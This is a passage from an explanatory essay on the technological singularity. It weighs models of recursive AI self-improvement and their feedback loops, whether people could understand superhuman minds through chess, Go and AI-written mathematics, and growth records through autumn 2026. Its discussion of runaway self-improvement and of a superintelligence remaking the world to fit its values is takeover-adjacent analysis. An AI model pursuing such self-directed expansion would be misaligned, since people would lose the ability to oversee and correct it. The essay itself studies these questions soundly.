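Benthall tried to support his assumption by examining how a program might improve its ability to make predictions. It could make its calculations more accurate until they were exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It couldn't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and it would have to get new evidence from the outside world. This is a good argument that a program cannot improve forever just by rewriting itself. But it doesn't show how far above human ability those limits are, and Benthall admits that it is not decisive.

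Thorstad thinks claims of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth are extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt them. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies greatly increased their spending.

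The semiconductor figure supports Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, but not his conclusion. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced about 21 doublings in that period. If the research needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold over that span, each doubling took only about 14% more than the last. With that increase, computing speed in Yudkowsky's series still becomes infinite, but after about four years and eight months instead of four years. Diminishing returns prevent a runaway only if difficulty grows faster than the ability to overcome it. Thorstad notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns.

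Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence may not grow as fast as hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs. If intelligence works like this, even runaway growth in hardware might raise it only gradually.

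The survey measured chess and Go by Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. So if a program's rating rises linearly, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's rises exponentially, and that ratio is also a reasonable measure of improvement. Thorstad is right that Bostrom can't simply assume that intelligence doubles along with hardware. But the survey doesn't show that intelligence grows linearly either, because that depends on how we measure it.

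Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can stop runaway growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Physical limits have a similar effect. Transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into a circuit makes it harder to cool.

These limits are good reasons to expect any runaway growth to end, but they don't rule out superhuman intelligence. A machine ten times as capable as the most capable person would still be superhuman. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and says diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He could therefore accept that machines will surpass people while rejecting the singularity as he defines it.

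### Three feedback loops

More recent work on this question tries to measure the returns to research on AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own development:

- **Software:** AI designs better training methods, data and other software. The main delay is the three months or so that it takes to train a new leading model.
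- **Chip technology:** AI designs better chips, which companies then have to manufacture. This takes many months.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more factories and more chips. A new factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last. The software feedback loop might cause runaway growth by itself, or runaway growth might also require one or both of the other two loops.

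Whether growth accelerates depends on how many times output doubles when research input doubles. Suppose output is the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. If doubling the research input more than doubles efficiency, the larger workforce achieves the next doubling faster than the last. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows. If it exactly doubles efficiency, this corresponds to p = 1.

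For the software loop, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each would take nearly three times as long, and the runaway would die out almost immediately. Estimates by the research organisation Epoch for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5. Both ranges span the dividing line, so they don't settle whether software alone could cause a runaway.

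The evidence for chips is more favourable to runaway growth. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. This agrees with Thorstad's semiconductor figures, in which an eighteenfold increase in research, or about four doublings, accompanied about 21 doublings of transistors. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower return in future, partly because AI would at first supply only the thinking and because chips are approaching physical limits, but they still think the return is likely to be above one.

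They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% if AI and robots also produce the chips. These are their judgments about what would happen after full automation. The estimates exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

Growth stays finite even in the favourable cases. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about 10¹³ before reaching physical limits. They compare this to about four jumps in ability as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3. They also use "intelligence explosion" loosely, to include a single large increase in the pace of progress with no further acceleration, so an explosion in their sense does not imply a finite-time singularity.

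### How strong is the loop in 2026?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. They mainly ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. They reject Good's inference that machines that design machines would unquestionably lead to an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or another input may become a bottleneck.

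Their model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability. They ask by what percentage the speed of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%. This percentage, called an elasticity, plays the same role as p. Below 1, progress gradually dies out unless people add more resources. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates.

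Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from three quantities:

| Quantity | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort | About 1 | Both appear to triple each year |
| Rise in AI capabilities when efficiency improves | About 4.5 index points per doubling | Scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power |
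| Rise in research effort when capabilities improve | About 9% per index point | Engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them |

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On these figures, doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, which raises research effort by a little under half. But research effort would have to double, or rise by about 15% per index point, for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

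The 9% figure is very uncertain. It comes from comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and for the end they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would require about a ninefold gain.

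They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Research also depends on experiments, so making engineers four times as productive does not make research four times as fast. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the benefit of each additional point has been growing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average.

The estimate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times a year that covers all the methods used to build a model. If that estimate were right and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough. An estimate of 2.5 times a year, which covers only the initial training of the largest models, would raise the threshold to about 18%. OpenAI has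 reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. This suggests research effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would also raise the threshold.

The finding that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which reasonable estimates one uses. Two of the paper's authors discuss an earlier version in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say the least certain link is the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

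This is consistent with the 50% chance that Davidson and colleagues give to the software loop. They ask what would happen once AI does all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measure a period in which people still did much of it. The two groups' estimates of the return to research, 1.2 and about 1, are also similar and close to the dividing line. The calibration also leaves out economic feedback, in which better AI earns more money and companies spend it on more chips. This feedback could make the whole process self-sustaining even if software research alone is not.

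An acceleration might also be temporary. In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, training depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If both start out using the same amount of computing power, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total. They call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". They also consider whether new algorithms might work well only with more training compute. Automated researchers might then discover excellent methods that nobody has enough chips to use.

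The loop could run away without producing general superhuman intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Machines might keep getting better at optimizing code, where a computer can quickly check the results, while remaining mediocre at work that is harder to judge. They would then not meet Good's definition, which required machines to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

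*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a measure like the reproduction number of a disease. The measure compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The threshold is 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction, and the model does not tie it to human-level ability or any other level. AI might cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. Companies could also make rapid progress below it by adding more people and chips, and could build a superhuman machine that way without starting runaway growth.

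## Arguments and experiments on whether people can understand minds that outperform them

The strength of the feedback loop has little to do with whether people could understand the machines it produces. A slow loop might still produce minds that nobody can follow, while any patient reader might be able to check the work of minds produced by a fast one. The idea that people could not understand such minds most clearly separates Vinge's concept of the singularity from the mere arrival of superhuman intelligence. He came to treat the runaway as a forecast, but he never dropped the idea that people would find it harder to understand what followed.

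### Goldfish and people

In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) asked Vinge what a singularity would mean for a culture. Vinge answered that he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He supported this mainly by comparing people faced with superhuman minds to a goldfish, which is "permanently clueless" about human affairs. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) prints a 2008 conversation in which he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon. He told the magazine *Reason* that events after the change would be as unimaginable to people as "opera is to a flatworm".

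Comparing people to goldfish assumes that a goldfish fails to understand people because they are so much more intelligent. In his 1998 commentary, Hanson instead attributed the failure to the goldfish's apparent inability to think abstractly. A goldfish presumably doesn't understand flatworms either. In theories of language, logic and computation, there is a sharp divide between very restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually work out a huge range of results. Hanson considered people general in this sense. He wrote that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if it is explained in enough detail. People might lack the concepts needed to understand the ablest new minds, but he saw little reason to think that those concepts couldn't be explained to them. He accepted that one person can handle only so much complexity,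 but groups already understand things that no single member does.

A lot depends on the word "eventually". A person with enough time and paper can carry out any calculation that a computer can, and still learn nothing about its purpose. A reader would need about 9,000 years to finish a billion-page explanation at 300 pages a day. Hanson's line between minds that can think abstractly and minds that can't doesn't rule out a second line above human ability. But Vinge had no evidence of one, and the goldfish is poor evidence either way because it is below the line we already know about.

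Hal Finney, who took part in the mailing list debate, doubted that simple animals are wholly clueless about people. In a post that Finney and colleagues preserve, he argued that insects have no understanding in the human sense but do have a working model of their surroundings. A butterfly avoids large animals, which is a sound policy towards people because some of them want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about posthuman behaviour without coming anywhere near posthuman thoughts.

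This is a fair point about prediction, but natural selection shaped insects' habits over a vast number of generations. People who met a new kind of mind would not have had generations to adapt to it.

### Predictions from goals and from limits

Bostrom objected to unpredictability, one of the three claims he found in Vinge's writing. He called it very strong because it means that people not only lack knowledge of the world after the singularity but cannot have it. If that were true, people would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity, since they could not tell what their choices would lead to.

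Bostrom based his own predictions on a superintelligence's goals. A superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world match its values very closely, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict the world's future. He thought the list of plausible values might be fairly short, because the first superintelligences would get their values from their makers. Each value would lead to its own final state. A superintelligence that valued only park benches would turn as much matter as it could into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a mind.

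Bostrom was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested to Kelly that we may see no other civilisations because they have become too weird for us to interact with. If Bostrom was right, even weird civilisations would expand, so their weirdness would not explain why we don't see them.

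The method depends on knowing the superintelligence's values. Bostrom acknowledged that people might give it the wrong ones by mistake, in which case they couldn't predict its behaviour from what they had wanted. It could also be hard to work out what a value leads to, such as what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would look like.

Nielsen looked instead for things that no mind could do. He pointed out that prediction doesn't require certainty, only a reason to think some futures more likely than others, as people had before the 1996 American presidential election. A proof that something is impossible therefore improves our predictions. In 1982, for example, physicists used only facts available since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that neither a classical nor a quantum computer can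 efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A superhuman mind would face the same limits. But Nielsen granted that they were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that people could say much about the social, political and economic institutions of a world with superhuman minds.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his replies, Vinge remarked that most people he had talked to before found it hard to believe that machines could ever equal human minds. His commentators mostly accepted that they could, but doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that anyone with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. He added that he had found this view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

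He then described a superhuman creature much like a person but with extraordinarily good intuition. Most of its thinking would happen outside its awareness, as most of ours probably does, and the part that made decisions might not be much deeper than a person. People could fairly easily imagine being such a creature, but that would not make its conclusions easy to follow. An experienced doctor may have a sound hunch but be unable to explain it, and this creature might have the same trouble with nearly everything it knew.

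Hanson wrote on the mailing list that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, although Vinge still liked to use the word. Vinge was still using it after he retired from teaching, when he told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the post-singularity world would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

Vinge told Orban in 2008 that he probably believed in the event horizon more strongly than most people did, but he granted, as he had in 1998, that the change might be less baffling to people who became smarter themselves. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had raised this objection to the word "singularity" when they met at a conference in 1982. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. The objection does not apply to the claim that the change would baffle people who stay as they are, and we can at least begin to test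 that claim on people now alive.

### Four things a weaker player might know

If "the singularity" meant only that people could not predict the future, the term would already apply. The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that by this definition the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", as are most aspects of the weather. He also asked how many people in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution, and how many in the 1440s foresaw a society in which most people could read.

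One of his readers answered that people can predict a good deal about markets and weather. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and people who argue about global warming disagree by only a few degrees. That is true, but if such rough predictions count as knowledge, so do Bostrom's and Nielsen's predictions about superhuman minds. A defender of Vinge would do better to accept Szabo's point and say that the claim was never just about prediction. People in 1975, for example, could understand the sexual revolution whether or not they had predicted it.

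Chess illustrates other things the claim might mean. An amateur playing a grandmaster will often fail to predict her next move, and if he could predict all of them, he could play as well as she does. He can still predict the outcome, because he knows that she wants to win and is a much better player. If her Elo rating is 800 points higher than his, she should score about 99 points in 100 games. After the game, she may be able to show him why a surprising move worked, and he may follow every step of an idea he would never have found. Even then, he may not know what it is like to see the board as she does.

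If a machine is better than people at choosing what to do, it follows more or less directly that people will often fail to predict its choices. It doesn't follow as directly that they will fail to predict the outcome, understand the machine's reasons or imagine its experience. Bostrom and Finney argued mainly about outcomes, and Hanson about reasons. The goldfish in Vinge's comparison can't follow people's reasons or imagine their lives, so the comparison doesn't show which of these abilities he expected people to lose.

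His claim adds something substantial to the idea of superhuman intelligence only if people could not follow the machine's reasons even afterwards and with help. It would not be enough that people could not imagine the machine's experience, because they may be equally unable to imagine a bat's.

### Learning from chess and Go programs

Some machines have far outperformed people at a single task for years, so researchers can study how much people learn from them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. At those ratings, the best human player could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

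Strong players at first reacted to such programs much as Vinge would have expected. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that in 1997 the program Deep Blue astonished the chess champion Garry Kasparov so much that he accused IBM's team of cheating. He stood by the accusation for nearly twenty years. In 2017 Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11.

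The best-known surprise was move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the program had calculated a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human player would make that move.

But human players then improved. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Choi and colleagues measured the quality of individual decisions in Go games. Quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off at a gain of two percentage points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

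Something else that changed in 2017 might have caused the improvement, so Shin and colleagues compared players who had the programs with players who did not. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues also found that human openings became much more inventive between 2018 and 2021, and that more novel play was associated with better decisions.

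Better moves do not prove better understanding, though. A player can memorise a program's opening without knowing why it works, and an opening that seems new in human games may have been played first by a program. *Hybrid social learning* describes an experiment in which researchers replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's more and more often over the centuries. The match rate rose steeply after 2017, as we would expect if people had begun to copy the programs.

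Another study came closer to testing whether people can grasp a program's ideas. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which mastered chess solely by playing against itself. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that exemplified the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

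*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version of the study published in *PNAS* in 2025, uses H for everything people know and can do and M for the machine's equivalent. It focuses on M − H, the part that only the machine has, and its prominent example is the 37th move. For our question, we also need to separate what people have not learned yet from anything they could never learn, because only the second would make the machine incomprehensible. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that at least some of AlphaZero's concepts are merely unfamiliar.

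The study had only four players, and practice with one type of position may improve a player's results even if he can't put the concept into words. A more serious limit is that researchers can teach only the concepts they manage to extract, which may be the easiest ones. So the study is fairly good evidence that people can learn something new from a superhuman player, but it doesn't estimate how much of that player's knowledge they could ever share.

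The levelling off in Go doesn't settle this either. Players may have absorbed everything in the programs' play that a person can grasp. Or they may understand much more than they can use in a game, where they have to calculate quickly and without help.

### Proofs that people can check before they understand them

Mathematics is a different test, because people can be certain a proof is correct before anyone understands it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

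OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. About 42% of the main results have such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If a proof passes this check and the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant, they have very good reason to believe the theorem, even if nobody has read the proof.

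A person could check any one of those steps, because each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In that sense, a Lean proof is the kind of fully detailed explanation that Hanson thought a general mind could always take in. But a mathematician who had checked a million steps might still not know which idea made the proof work, or whether the same idea would solve other problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that mathematicians have this worry about the new results and question whether the solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on the reasoning.

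Careful readers still have to check the results that lack Lean proofs. Mint reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says experts found the error. If outside experts did find the error, at least one of them followed at least one of the arguments closely enough to find the mistake within a day.

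Other readers could not make sense of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the model's claimed solutions. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, and Michael Douglas of Harvard, who called the day of the release the start of "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

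These complaints may be about bad writing rather than deep ideas. An unreadable paper can contain a simple argument, and people write unreadable papers too. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a human edited at least the write-up on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, and that OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results.

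The first assessments came within days of the release, so the useful evidence will come later. If mathematicians can explain the main proofs to one another in a few years, the manuscripts were just hard to read. Vinge's claim will have some real support if able specialists study a correct proof for years, with the model's help, and still can't say why it works.

Mathematicians may also find it hard to understand why the model worked on certain problems. Several told *Scientific American* that they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had generated these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point, so the suspicion is unconfirmed.

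It is also uncertain how far some of the model's ideas go beyond human ones. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and said the model had found it in about 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If the allegation is true, people who manage to follow the proof will partly be following human ideas.

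### A mind superior in every field

Chess and Go have fixed rules and clear results, and in mathematics the proof assistant Lean can check proofs. People therefore know that the machine's answer is good before they understand it, which gives them a reason to keep studying it. They would have no such check for a new constitution or theory of ethics. A superhuman mind might produce one much better than anything people had thought of, and they might be unable to tell it from nonsense.

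A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero also has the advantage that the rules of chess stay fixed and the rest of his life is familiar. If superhuman minds transformed medicine, law, science and politics at the same time, people might be able to understand any one of the changes but not have time to understand them all. Nobody has tested this experimentally. Moves and proofs also provide little evidence about the strongly superhuman minds that Vinge imagined merging with one another.

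People may, however, be able to understand a superhuman machine better than the experiments suggest, because AlphaZero cannot explain anything and Schut and colleagues had to extract its concepts. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires, would also surpass them at teaching. It could find out what each listener already knew, choose the right examples and try again when an explanation failed. Whether it would try to teach people, and do so honestly, would depend on its goals.

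## Growth records and current measurements of AI

Acceleration and discontinuity are easier to check than incomprehensibility because people have kept records of population, economic output and, more recently, the abilities of AI models. These records can show that a trend has sped up or broken, but not that a superhuman mind caused the change. The most famous curve used to calculate an exact date for a singularity did not involve superhuman minds.

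### A population due to become infinite in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They fitted them to the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the curve 1/(T − t), with T on 13 November 2026. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%.

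Von Foerster and his colleagues chose this kind of curve because they supposed that a larger human population would grow at a faster *percentage* rate. Animals in a crowded place compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise, but people can communicate and cooperate against nature. In the growth equation used earlier for machine intelligence, their curve corresponds to p of about 2.

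The formula predicted population well at first. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found in an essay in *Science* that the formula was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The table compares the formula's predictions with the population figures in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*.

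| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the actual number, and 179 billion for 13 November 2025, a year before the population it predicts becomes infinite.

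Population growth fell behind the formula in the 1970s, but the population stayed above the formula's curve until the mid-1990s because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s. The population grew by 20% over the 1970s, slightly less than the formula's 21%, and by 18.5% over the 1980s, instead of 27%. The formula's percentage growth rate keeps rising, reaching about 26% a year by 2023. According to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, the actual rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and was 0.9% in 2023.

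For the *Newsweek* article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) asked two academics about the prediction when the date arrived. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern thought the three scientists had combined serious analysis with deliberate showmanship, and said the formula became less accurate from about 1993.

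Cohen explained the failure by saying that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a little unfair, because von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children, although they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday to happen and was interested in how a population might regulate itself. But the formula had no term for people choosing to have fewer children, and they did so without any central mechanism.

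Birchenall's more general explanation is that the mathematics was sound, but von Foerster had mistaken the demographic conditions of his time for permanent ones. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have made a similar mistake and predicted today's population by the year 1000.

The close fit made the date look more certain than it was. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They took the shrinking error as a sign of reliability, but it measures uncertainty about the date only if the formula continues to hold. Even with that formula, the data fit other dates. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model, notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is raised to 1.17.

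A finite-time singularity can be a claim about ordinary people, and it can fit two thousand years of data and still be false. Growth stopped following the old trend in the late twentieth century, which is a kind of discontinuity, but the change was a slowdown and was not caused by superhuman intelligence.

### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that information technology was about to cause runaway economic growth. He defined the singularity as a large upward break in the growth trend. By his definition, a superhuman machine would matter only through its effect on output.

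If computers and software could increasingly replace workers, more of each year's income would go to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and so on) and less to workers. Capital would also become cheaper and more plentiful. Nordhaus asked whether the economic statistics showed such changes. A participant in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised six of his tests:

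| What Nordhaus measured | Expected as a singularity approaches | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing down |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising by about 0.5% a year, so roughly a century away |
| Price of capital | Falls quickly | Falling fairly slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Becomes dominant | Rising, but more than a century away |
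| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing down |

Four of these six tests fail outright. The other two show trends in the right direction, but far too slow for a singularity this century. Another participant counted seven tests, five that failed and two that put the singularity at least a hundred years away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the participants took to mean not before 2100.

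The failed tests are good evidence that no economic runaway was under way when Nordhaus collected his data, but weaker evidence about later decades. The estimates of a century assume that each share keeps rising at its current rate, which a runaway would by definition change. The wage test also depends on Nordhaus's model of the economy. Wages could rise because each worker has more capital to work with, but if machines could do everything a worker does, wages might fall even as output exploded.

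Participants in the discussion also criticised Nordhaus's method. One thought it relied on fairly little data, all of it short-term, and on strong assumptions about how technology would change the economy. He compared it with a projection by David Roodman, who fitted a curve with random disturbances to a single long-run trend and made fewer assumptions about its causes. Roodman's approach also has a problem, because periods of fast or slow growth tend to persist. The same participant estimated that the previous forty years or so of relative stagnation should push any such forecast back by at least 20 to 40 years. He also suspected that population growth had driven much of the historical acceleration. If so, the slowdown in population growth that made von Foerster's formula fail also removes one reason to expect the economy to accelerate as it did in the past.

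Nordhaus had circulated a version of the paper by September 2015, and the final version appeared in 2021, so none of his tests covers the economy since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They are worth repeating. Heavy spending on data centres should raise information technology's share of capital fairly soon, while productivity might not respond for years. Even if every test passed, we would know only that the economy was changing as Nordhaus predicted, not whether the machines were superhuman or merely cheap.

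### AI up to the autumn of 2026

AI systems now outperform experts at some difficult tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, although that was on an earlier version of the problem set. Probably no single mathematician could match Astra's score across so many fields.

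These results show superhuman performance in particular tasks, so we can ask whether progress has sped up or broken from its earlier trend at around the same time. Epoch's Capabilities Index is one of the few measures that cover enough years to check. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year. On a graph, the best scores look like two fairly straight lines that meet in 2024.

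The bend is a real acceleration, but the kind of runaway Good described probably did not cause it. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote a few per cent of the code added to its products and systems before February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. If other companies were similar, progress sped up when AI was doing little of the work, then continued at a roughly steady rate while AI took over most of the coding. AI may still have helped in the later period, since progress might have slowed without it. But the index doesn't show the extra acceleration that a strong feedback loop would produce.

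METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete in 50% of attempts, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. It estimated this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since given doubling times of about four months.

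A doubling time would shorten early in a finite-time singularity, but it would also shorten if a faster exponential trend replaced a slower one, which is how Epoch's index looks. More measurements of the most capable models would help to distinguish these, but METR has nearly run out of tasks that are long enough. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks would not show whether the next model could manage a week's work or a year's.

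Anthropic has looked more directly for a feedback loop. In a system card from September 2026, a safety report that accompanies a new model, it found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress caused by AI. In the same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

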